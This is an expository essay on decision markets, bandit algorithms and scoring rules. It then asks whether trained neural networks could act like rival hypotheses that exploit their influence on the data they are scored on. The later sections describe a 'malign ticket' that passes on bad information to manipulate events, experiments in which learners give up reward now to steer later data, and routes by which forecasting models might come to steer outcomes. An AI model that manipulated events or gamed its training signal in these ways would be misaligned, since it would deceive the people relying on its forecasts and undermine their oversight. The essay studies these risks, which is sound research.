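Computer scientists call the hospital's difficulty a *bandit problem*, after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about what the others would have paid. Peter Auer and colleagues designed two well-known algorithms for the hardest version, in which an adversary may set the payouts. Both algorithms divide the observed payout by the probability of choosing that lever.

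EXP3 keeps a weight for each action and chooses at random, favouring actions with more weight. If it takes action $a$ and gets a reward $r$, it credits that action with $r/d_a$ and the others with zero. On average, each action's credit equals its true reward, by the same cancellation as before. EXP3 then multiplies the action's weight by $e^{\eta r/d_a}$, where $\eta$ is a small number that controls how fast it learns.

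EXP4 does the same with advisers. Each adviser recommends an action, and the algorithm credits everyone who recommended the action it took. In the hospital, G and T would recommend A, and S would recommend B. If a recovery is worth one point, G and T earn an average credit of 0.7 per patient and S earns 0.3, so S loses no matter which treatment the hospital currently favours.

A standard version of EXP4 comes with a guarantee. With $n$ patients, $K$ treatments and $N$ hypotheses, the expected number of recoveries falls short of what the best hypothesis's recommendations would have achieved by at most

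$$\sqrt{2nK\log N}.$$

For two treatments, 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 patients, that is about 526 recoveries, or 5% of patients. For a million patients it is about 0.5%. The Bayesian guarantee covered only forecasts that the hospital tested, so S could satisfy it while patients did badly. This guarantee covers patients' outcomes, but it assumes that treating one patient doesn't change the results for later ones.

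EXP4 achieves this by not scoring hypotheses on accuracy. G is wrong about B, but it recommends the right treatment, so it scores as well as T. The hospital would learn which hypotheses to follow, but not necessarily how well either treatment works.

A reader of Demski's proposals for repairing futarchy suggested a market on the same model. Investors would put money behind policies instead of betting on what the policies would do. The government would choose each policy with a probability proportional to the money behind it. Afterwards, the backers of the chosen policy would lose money according to how far its result fell short of the best possible one, and the backers of the other policies would receive that money.

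In such a market, a rich trader can't block a policy for free, as one can in the futarchy exploit. To keep A from being chosen, the trader must put money behind B and lose some of it whenever B does badly. But the commenter acknowledged that investing would be risky even for a trader who knew exactly what would happen. If A is the best policy but still imperfect, its backers lose money every time the government chooses it and profit only when the government chooses another policy.

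The commenter suspected that the best design would run both kinds of market, with the policy market making the decision and ordinary decision markets supplying forecasts to make its results less noisy. This design is attractive because a false forecast could slow learning without controlling the decision. The commenter thought an optimality theorem could probably be proved but did not offer one.

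### Paying for recommendations

A decision-maker who only wants to know what to do can ask for a recommendation and pay the adviser a share of the results. An adviser paid 1% of the profit, for example, wants the decision-maker to take the most profitable action, so no lottery is needed. Chen and colleagues work out which kinds of preferences allow this with one adviser, and maximising an expected value is one of them.

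Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the idea in 2020 with *decision scoring rules*, which reward an expert for recommending the best action and for saying truthfully how good it will be. They showed that such rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays one dollar if the patient recovers, and the hospital offers small amounts of shares at every price from zero to one dollar. An expert who expects a recovery rate of $u$ should buy all the shares priced below $u$. Someone who buys up to a price of $v$ can expect a profit of

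$$\int_0^v (u - x)\,dx = uv - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

The expert's expected profit is greatest when $v = u$, so the purchases reveal the expert's true estimate. It is then $u^2/2$, or 24.5 cents for a treatment that cures 70% of patients and 4.5 cents for one that cures 30%. The expert therefore wants the hospital to use the better treatment, even if the worse one would be easier to forecast.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a rule that always rewards the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty about only one other thing, the expected value of the recommended action. It can't also reward the expert for forecasting details such as which side effects the patients will have. With several experts, the rule can't let any of them profit from a project's failure, because an expert who stood to profit would have a reason to recommend the project. This rules out short-selling, the usual way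 for a sceptic to make money from an overpriced share.

*Decision auctions* apply the idea to a group. The hospital auctions one share in each treatment, gives the patient the treatment whose share sells for more, and refunds the payment for the other share. The buyer of the chosen treatment's share receives a dollar if the patient recovers. Suppose G, S and T each bid what they think a share is worth. The highest bid for A is 70 cents, from G and T, and the highest for B is 50 cents, from G, so the hospital gives A. S's bid of 5 cents for A has no effect, so a pessimist can no longer keep a treatment from being tested by forecasting that it will fail.

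An optimist can still get the wrong treatment chosen. If they value B at 90 cents and pay that much, they lose 60 cents per patient on average. With $60, they can keep the hospital on B for about 100 patients before running out of money, and about 40 fewer of those patients recover than would have under A.

Demski thinks decision auctions suit decisions better than prediction markets do, but conceded in 2025 that the auctions favour whoever most underestimates the risks. In Demski's view, prediction markets may experiment too little to learn, whereas decision auctions may experiment too much but will learn. That trade-off is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but if a single mistake could be fatal, letting the greatest optimist decide seems worse than sometimes failing to learn.

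### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this way of learning to define rational choice for agents with limited computing power. In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it, but makes no forecasts about the other options. Each round, the agent also estimates the reward it will get.

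The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to follow that hypothesis's recommendation in infinitely many rounds, which form a *test set* $M$, and keep a record of the results:

$$\text{record} = \sum_{t \in M} (\text{reward}_t - \text{promise}_t).$$

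The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

Suppose a hospital gives B and estimates a 30% recovery rate, while a hypothesis recommends A and promises 69%. The hospital must test A. Since A cures 70% of patients, the hypothesis's record tends to rise, and the hospital can't keep rejecting it without raising its own estimate to at least 69%. The hospital's estimates can't stay above its results, so it must also achieve about 69%. It can do that only by giving A to nearly everyone. S's prediction that A cures 5% has no effect, because S doesn't recommend A.

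The same reasoning deals with the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that promises ten dollars for taking the ten would outbid the agent's estimate, and the first test would confirm the hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always pays at least a certain amount, the agent learns to get at least that much on average. The result also covers options that pay at random, and ones that only look random to an agent with limited computing power. For example, an agent might choose between a sure payment and a bet that pays one dollar if a remote binary digit of π is 1. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the bet when the sure payment is below 50 cents and to refuse it otherwise. They also show that agents with limited computing power can meet the conditions for these results.

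The tests can become steadily rarer, provided they never stop, instead of taking up a fixed share of decisions as they do under the hospital's 1% rule. But the theory covers only the reward for the present decision, not the consequences for later ones, so the agent will test a hypothesis that predicts a wonderful result even when the test requires an irreversible action. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so they don't limit how badly the agent does in the first thousand rounds.

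### Scoring forecasts against a substitute

Because nobody sees the results of the actions not taken, forecasters could instead predict something that the decision-maker will see whichever action it takes. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose asking them to forecast a private signal that the decision-maker already has. The decision can't affect the signal, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works, and the decision-maker can take the best action every time.

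The signals in their simulations are right two thirds of the time. Suppose the hospital has a laboratory test that comes back positive for 2/3 of the patients whom A would cure and 1/3 of those it wouldn't. T gives A a 70% chance of curing a patient, so it should give a positive result a probability of 57%. S gives A a 5% chance, so it should give a positive result 35%. Even if the hospital treats every patient with B, testing them all will shift the odds from S towards T. Each result moves the log odds by 0.097 on average, so about 15 tests provide as much evidence as trying A on one patient, and testing about 18 patients would cancel S's lead of 6 to 1.

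This works only if the hypotheses include the same relationship between the signal and the outcome. A hypothesis in which the test is unrelated to recovery could correctly forecast a positive result 57% of the time and still predict that A cures 5%, and no number of laboratory results would count against it.

Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variants for a decision-maker without a signal. The decision-maker can give one adviser a share of the profit in exchange for their signal, or pay two people according to how well their signals agree, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. The other forecasters then predict one of these signals. Both variants assume that the people who supply signals don't collude with each other or with the forecasters. In simulations of the basic version, learning programs performed nearly as well as a Bayesian model that had everyone's information.

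More recent work addresses the risk that advisers may influence the evaluation itself. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers paid advisers whose reports a language model reads and judges. An adviser's report should affect the decision but not the evidence used to grade the report, a separation Della Penna calls *settlement factorization*. For example, a company that hires a contractor to move its computer system might base the contractor's pay on hidden tests or a later audit rather than on the contractor's own account of the work.

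Some influence usually leaks through. Let $\gamma$ be what an adviser expects to lose by lying when the evaluation is clean, $D$ the most that the adviser could gain from a different decision, $L$ the amount by which the payment can vary with the evaluation, and $\varepsilon$ the most by which the adviser's report can shift the probability of any evaluation. Honesty remains the best policy if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

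With $\gamma$ = $10, $D$ = $4, $L$ = $50 and a leak of 5%, the right-hand side is $9, which is less than $\gamma$, so honesty is safe. At 12%, the last term alone is $12, which exceeds $\gamma$. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but they can't make up for the adviser's control over the evaluation, because $L$ would grow along with $\gamma$.

S would pass this test without any leak. Its forecasts help to choose treatment B, which the design allows, but they don't affect how patients do under B. Della Penna presents the method as a way to protect the incentives that other scoring rules create, and says that the problem of advice affecting decisions remains. A hospital would still need something like the division by probability to create the incentive.

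These rules are not yet routine to implement. Brown and McCormick (2026) are designing a market for reasoning in groups. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, they describe making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem and say that their own system doesn't yet do so in a principled way.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

Most of these remedies assume that forecasters care only about their payments, not which action the decision-maker takes. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) give the example of a climate scientist with ties to construction companies, who might exaggerate the risk of extreme weather to encourage spending on flood barriers. They show that how far any scheme can reduce manipulation depends partly on how sensitive the decision is to the forecasts.

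One answer is to compensate the forecaster. If an expert's firm would earn $5,000 from treatment A, the hospital could pay the expert $5,000 whenever it chose B. The expert would then have no preference between the treatments, and an ordinary scoring rule could reward honesty. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules of this kind. They require the decision-maker to know what the expert stands to gain, and the model covers forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect.

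*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) describes a scheme in which the same people forecast and vote. They first forecast how each project would affect outsiders. They then buy votes, at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, and a lottery picks the project, favouring those with more votes. Every project has some chance of being picked, so the scheme can divide forecast payments by that chance, and nobody gains by voting for a project just because they forecast it well. With two projects, the result approaches the best possible one as each person's stake becomes small compared with the total. The organisers need to know something about how much people value the projects.

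Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, tested what happens when some forecasters have a stake in the decision and nobody compensates them. They ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders and four managers, mostly trading and voting over 14 rounds.

In each round, one of three states was true. The experimenters told half the traders that one of the false states was false and told the other half that the other one was, so the traders collectively knew the true state. The traders had two minutes to trade three kinds of ticket, one for each state, which paid 10 points if that state was true. The managers saw the prices and voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state earned the managers and most traders 400 points, a wrong policy lost them 400, and the status quo earned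 them 100.

In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who would get 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy for the state that the manipulators knew to be false. In half the sessions, everybody knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance.

| | No manipulators, and everyone knew | No manipulators, but people were unsure | Manipulators, and everyone knew | Manipulators, but people were unsure |
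|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Managers chose the right policy | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |
| Managers chose the manipulators' policy | 2% | 5% | 21% | 20% |

Manipulators made the prices less informative but didn't usually make them wrong. The managers' distrust of the prices caused further losses. When there were no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, always following the highest price would have earned them 374 points on average, while their actual votes were worth 237. When manipulators were present, following the price was still better on average than the status quo, but the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 points they could have had by ignoring the market. Many voted against prices that were right. In the rounds with manipulators where one price was at least four times the next highest, that price pointed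 to the true state in 25 of 28 cases.

The comparison between rounds with and without manipulators is convincing, because Choo and colleagues assigned them at random and the differences are large. The effect of suspicion alone is less certain, because the fall in votes for the right policy, from 88% to 71%, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants were also students with only a few hours to learn how much to trust the prices.

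The traders' tickets paid out according to the true state, whatever the managers decided, so nobody got a refund and every forecast was tested. Dividing by probability is meant to provide this same property. The manipulators still distorted the prices, because the policy was worth far more to them than the tickets. They averaged more than 600 points, compared with the 250 they would have earned by doing nothing and letting the managers choose correctly.

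An ordinary hypothesis in a predictor has only its weight to gain or lose. If the hospital scores all its forecasts properly, the hypothesis can't recover any weight it gives up to change a decision. A strategic hypothesis that cared about which treatment patients received could still accept that loss, and it could do considerable damage before its weight ran out.

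## Whether trained neural networks behave like competing hypotheses

The predictor in Demski's argument holds many hypotheses and moves weight between them. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by *gradient descent*. A network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of examples, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the loss on those examples, then nudges each one in the direction that would have reduced it. Gradient descent adjusts one model instead of reweighting many, so it isn't obvious that any part of a network can gain when other parts predict badly.

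### What gradient descent leaves out

In the pharmacy example, a forecast of $p$ made the true chance of a shortage $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, and the forecaster's expected penalty was $0.2 + 0.1p$. The penalty therefore rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in $p$. This slope has two parts:

$$0.1 = \underbrace{2\,(p - f(p))}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{0.5\,(1 - 2p)}_{\text{influence}}.$$

The accuracy part is the effect of changing the forecast while the chance of a shortage stays the same. The influence part comes from the change in that chance.

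Ordinary training uses only the accuracy part of the slope, because it treats the recorded outcomes as given. That part is zero at 40%, so gradient descent moves the forecast to the fixed point there and stops. A method that followed the whole slope would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 0%.

If developers collect all the data before training starts, nothing the network does can change the data, so no part of the network can gain by influencing them. Pattern asked Demski how parts of a network could compete over a training set. Demski agreed that the argument doesn't apply to data that can't be manipulated, and said it applies most directly to *online learning*, in which a system keeps learning from new events.

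Even then, each update normally leaves out the influence part. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a model that developers repeatedly retrain on data it has affected. For example, a video platform might promote videos with a high predicted watch time, which makes people watch them for longer. Suppose watch time is 10% video quality and 90% the platform's own prediction. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 22 rounds about 90% of the original error is gone, and the predictions approach video quality. If the influence is so strong that ordinary retraining diverges, a penalty on large predictions can stabilise it. Hardt also proves that, under suitable conditions, retraining converges even when the model takes just one gradient step after each deployment.

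These results require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data. If a hospital never gives treatment A, its records can't correct a network that is too pessimistic about A. Gradient descent can therefore remove the reward for steering and still leave untested forecasts uncorrected.

Language models can affect their later training data too, because people publish text that the models wrote. Hardt shows that if a tenth of each new training set is genuine and the rest comes from the latest model, the error again falls by a tenth per round. If developers also keep all the old data, the error falls far more slowly, and the total number of rounds eventually has to grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Both calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. In experiments with real language models, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that political bias could grow, shrink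 or reverse over repeated training, depending on the lean of the human-written data.

### Networks that learn while people use them

Replying to Pattern, Demski also raised the possibility that training may produce a network that keeps learning on its own. Language models do this to some extent through *in-context learning*, adapting to the text they are given without any change to their parameters.

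In-context learning can look a lot like reweighting hypotheses. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that a trained network's answers in three artificial settings resembled a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a similar account for large language models. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Bayesian-looking answers don't show that gradient descent itself performs Bayesian updating over a network's parameters.

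If something like Bayes' rule operates within a conversation, Demski's argument could apply there, because the model's answer affects what the user writes next, and that reply becomes evidence about which internal predictor to trust. The artificial tasks can't test this, because the network's answers don't change the examples that follow.

### A network as a bundle of tickets

Demski connects Bayesian predictors to neural networks mainly through the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin introduced in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). The hypothesis is that a large network with random starting parameters contains a much smaller subnetwork, the winning ticket, that could learn the task about as well by itself. Researchers find the ticket by training the whole network, deleting the less important connections, resetting the rest to their starting values and training again.

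Demski used a looser version, in which a big network works mainly like a collection of hypotheses, and training strengthens the good ones and weakens the bad ones. This goes beyond the original claim, because a subnetwork that can learn well on its own doesn't necessarily act as a separate predictor inside the full network.

In Demski's simplified picture, each ticket ends in one neuron, and training mainly decides how much the network's output relies on each of these neurons. Call ticket $i$'s forecast $h_i$ and the network's reliance on it $v_i$. The output is then $\hat y = \sum_i v_i h_i$. If $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, gradient descent on squared error changes each $v_i$ in proportion to

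$$(y - \hat y)\,h_i.$$

The ten hypotheses from the hospital ward can serve as tickets, each with an initial reliance of 0.1. After M's warning, M correctly forecasts 50% and the others still forecast 1%, so the network's output is 5.9%. On average, the reliance on M grows 50 times as fast as the reliance on any rival. If training changes only these reliances, they settle at about 0.98 for M and 0.12 for each rival, so M dominates the output, much as it did under Bayes' rule.

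Trained networks differ from Bayesian hypotheses in two important ways. First, M's rivals lose nothing when the network relies more on M, because its reliances on the tickets needn't add up to one. Second, training normally changes the tickets internally, so the rivals can learn. If each ticket has one adjustable constant that raises or lowers its forecast, about 70% of the first correction comes from relying more on M, and most of the rest comes from raising the tickets' forecasts. Once the rivals also forecast 50%, M no longer has an advantage. A Bayesian hypothesis that is a fixed number can't change its forecast in this way.

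Gradient descent also does not reinforce writing the warning, because the calculation leaves out the warning's effect on the ward. It reinforces M's forecast but creates no direct pressure to strengthen or remove the part that writes the warning.

Pattern expected gradient descent to eliminate neurons that passed on bad information, and didn't see where in a network the tickets were. Demski replied to the first objection with an example of a malign ticket that sometimes passes on bad information to manipulate events. Training penalises the ticket each time, but it recovers because it is the best predictor overall and keeps creating situations that its rivals predict badly. This reply assumes that the ticket has a sophisticated strategy and that training does little to improve the other tickets internally.

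### How separate the parts of a network are

Recent research makes Pattern's question about where the tickets are look more serious. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) review the evidence in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* and conclude that the original lottery ticket hypothesis seems to hold broadly. But the procedure for finding tickets is very sensitive to training settings and has had little direct practical use. They quote Frankle saying in 2023 that people shouldn't be working on lottery tickets as a research area, although the work had useful lessons.

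A network that has already had general training may also have no single winning ticket. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) further trained small Qwen2.5 language models on mathematics and logic, changing only a random 1% of the parameters. Nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried did as well as or better than training every parameter, even though any two selections overlapped only as much as chance would predict. Performance collapsed when they trained fewer than about 0.01% of the parameters.

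The selections are better described as different ways to adjust the same model than as the many rival hypotheses the title suggests, because the other 99% of the parameters still helped to produce each answer.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) comes closer to a contest between rivals. It tests a method that randomly changes a large language model's parameters, keeps the versions that do best on a task and combines their answers by vote. The method was competitive with standard training methods, which suggested that many specialists lie close to a large model's original parameters. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, then matched or beat these results on most reasoning tasks by adding random biases to the model's output scores instead of changing its parameters. Varied answers, selection and voting may therefore explain the gains without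 any such specialists.

The best direct evidence about competition inside one network comes from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to label handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with their labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them. The network could find the matching character and copy its label, or it could remember which label usually went with the third character and choose that one from the two shown.

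The copying strategy dominated at first, and the memory strategy later replaced it. Both were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training examples. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, those versions behaved almost as before. The two strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first layer. The memory strategy's slow growth also helped the copying strategy appear.

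So parts of a network can compete, but these two also shared much of their machinery, which makes them a poor match for Bayesian hypotheses, whose forecasts don't depend on one another. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) analyse one subnetwork that learns the right feature and another that learns a misleading shortcut, but they assume the two are separate. In their test on coloured digits, the network learned to use colour first and the digits' shapes later, and smaller training batches reduced its reliance on colour. The competing strategies could not change the data in this study or the handwriting one.

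### A loss that depends on an internal value

Demski also gave an example of what can happen when the loss depends on something that gradient descent doesn't track. The training calculation treats the loss as depending only on the network's output, $X$, but the loss also depends on the gap between $X$ and an internal value, $Y$. The loss favours a high $X$ when the gap is large and a low $X$ when it is small. A high $X$ in turn favours a small gap, and a low $X$ favours a large one.

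Starting from a large gap, $X$ rises. The high $X$ then favours a smaller gap, the smaller gap favours a lower $X$, and the lower $X$ favours a larger gap again. In a simple mathematical version, let $x$ and $g$ be the distances of the output and the gap from their middle values, and let each update be

$$x' = x + \eta g, \qquad g' = g - \eta x.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the pair circles the middle point about once every 63 steps and ends each lap 37% further from it. The pair never settles, and its motion isn't directed at any goal.

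Demski called the example extremely artificial. It was meant to show that a network with an unnoticed influence on its own loss might thrash aimlessly rather than manipulate events to improve its score. Hudson's intensive care unit example is more realistic, since repeated training makes the forecast keep crossing the 70% threshold.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training method could make learners exploit their influence on the data. They call an incentive hidden when influencing the data would improve a learner's score but the training method doesn't lead the learner to do so.

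In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

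| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. The training method was supposed to make the learner maximize only the present reward, so a learner passed the test by defecting.

Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now failed, especially in large populations with frequent copying. The copying step selects learners by their results, which include the benefits of their earlier actions.

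Some learners failed even when copying happened after every step, which left no time to reward a delayed benefit. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, which makes its score look better. Even without copying, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed for a similar reason in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it particular starting conditions.

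Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner gets the benefit of each action. With swapping, every Q-learning run passed and both tests came close to their original results, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in small populations with copying at every step.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because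 the copies of the service diverged and came to need different recommendations.

These are toy environments, but the tests show clearly that selection can bring back an incentive that gradient descent leaves out. They don't reproduce Demski's predictor, because without swapping, each learner has its own world and keeps the benefits of improving it. Demski's hypotheses share one world, so an improvement also helps their rivals.

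Swapping makes the experiment more like Demski's case and may create the opposite incentive. If the next learner in an environment is a rival, a learner can improve its relative score by leaving that environment in a worse state. Defecting does this in the second test, but it also counts as a pass, so the test can't show whether swapping rewards sabotage.

### Four ways a model could come to exploit its influence

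Hudson lists four ways this could happen even if developers never train a model on the effects of its predictions.

The first is learned search. A network might learn to compare several forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. If it could predict how the pharmacy's customers would react, it could find the 0% forecast by itself. Such a network would behave like a strategic hypothesis.

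Trained networks could also come to behave like competing hypotheses if something other than gradient descent selects among them, as in population-based training. Economic competition could have the same effect if hospitals kept buying whichever forecasting system had the best record, whether that record came from accuracy or influence. Bengio and colleagues' rule against choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after release would prevent some of this selection.

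A model could also generalise badly from historical data. On old records, "forecast accurately" and "make the forecast score well" lead to the same behaviour, so training can't distinguish them. The two rules lead to different behaviour once people act on the forecasts, and the network may have learned the second.

The fourth way is to train powerful models without gradients. This has become more realistic since Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the parameters of language models with billions of them by a method called *evolution strategies*. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, the method makes $N$ copies of a model, adds different random noise $\epsilon_n$ to each copy's parameters and measures each copy's reward. It then updates the original parameters $\theta$:

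$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat r_n\,\epsilon_n,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat r_n$ is the copy's reward after normalisation, which compares it with the other copies' rewards. The parameters move towards the noise that earned high rewards.

Whether this method rewards influence depends on where the rewards come from. If every copy made forecasts for its own pharmacy, the updates would on average follow the whole slope, including the part that comes from influence, and push the forecast towards 0%. Only accuracy would count if every copy forecast the same past records. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) runs the method with far larger populations and finds that training a language model from scratch requires them. Much of the work on fine-tuning uses mathematics problems, whose answers don't depend on the model's output.

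### Language models trained to forecast events

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on real forecasting questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters answers questions about future events with probabilities. Its reward for each answer is the negative squared error.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live forecasting. They search for information, make forecasts and learn from the real outcomes, and their forecasts improved over consecutive days of training. This is online learning, the setting in which Demski thought the problem most likely. However, *FutureWorld* uses GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. All the answers face the same outcome, so none gets extra reward for having changed it. As in the pharmacy calculation, the training seems to reward only accuracy,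 even if someone published one of the forecasts.

*AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on the sum of their scores over several forecast dates. If people acted on an early forecast in a way that made later outcomes easier to predict, the agent would be rewarded for that influence. The paper attributes improvement to finding better information and turning it into better probabilities, and does not address this possibility.

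A lone forecaster whose predictions affect events can gain by making extreme forecasts, but the forecasts alone wouldn't reveal this influence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training for too long on outcomes can also push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which it treats as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Earlier training of this kind had improved squared-error scores by 5–10%.

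Tests in which forecasts might influence events are still rare. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories. Nobody had tested whether its skill carried over to trading with real money, where its forecasts could affect prices.

None of these experiments directly tests whether rival hypotheses steer decisions. The studies of competition inside networks use data that the networks can't influence, and the forecasting studies don't look for rival predictors inside the model. Krueger and colleagues' learners compete and influence their data, but they don't pool their forecasts to choose an action. Wang and Pfeiffer's urn simulations are closer to a direct test, because the programs could steer the choice of urn. But those programs were separate, and a direct test would need to look for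 the same behaviour among parts of a single trained network.
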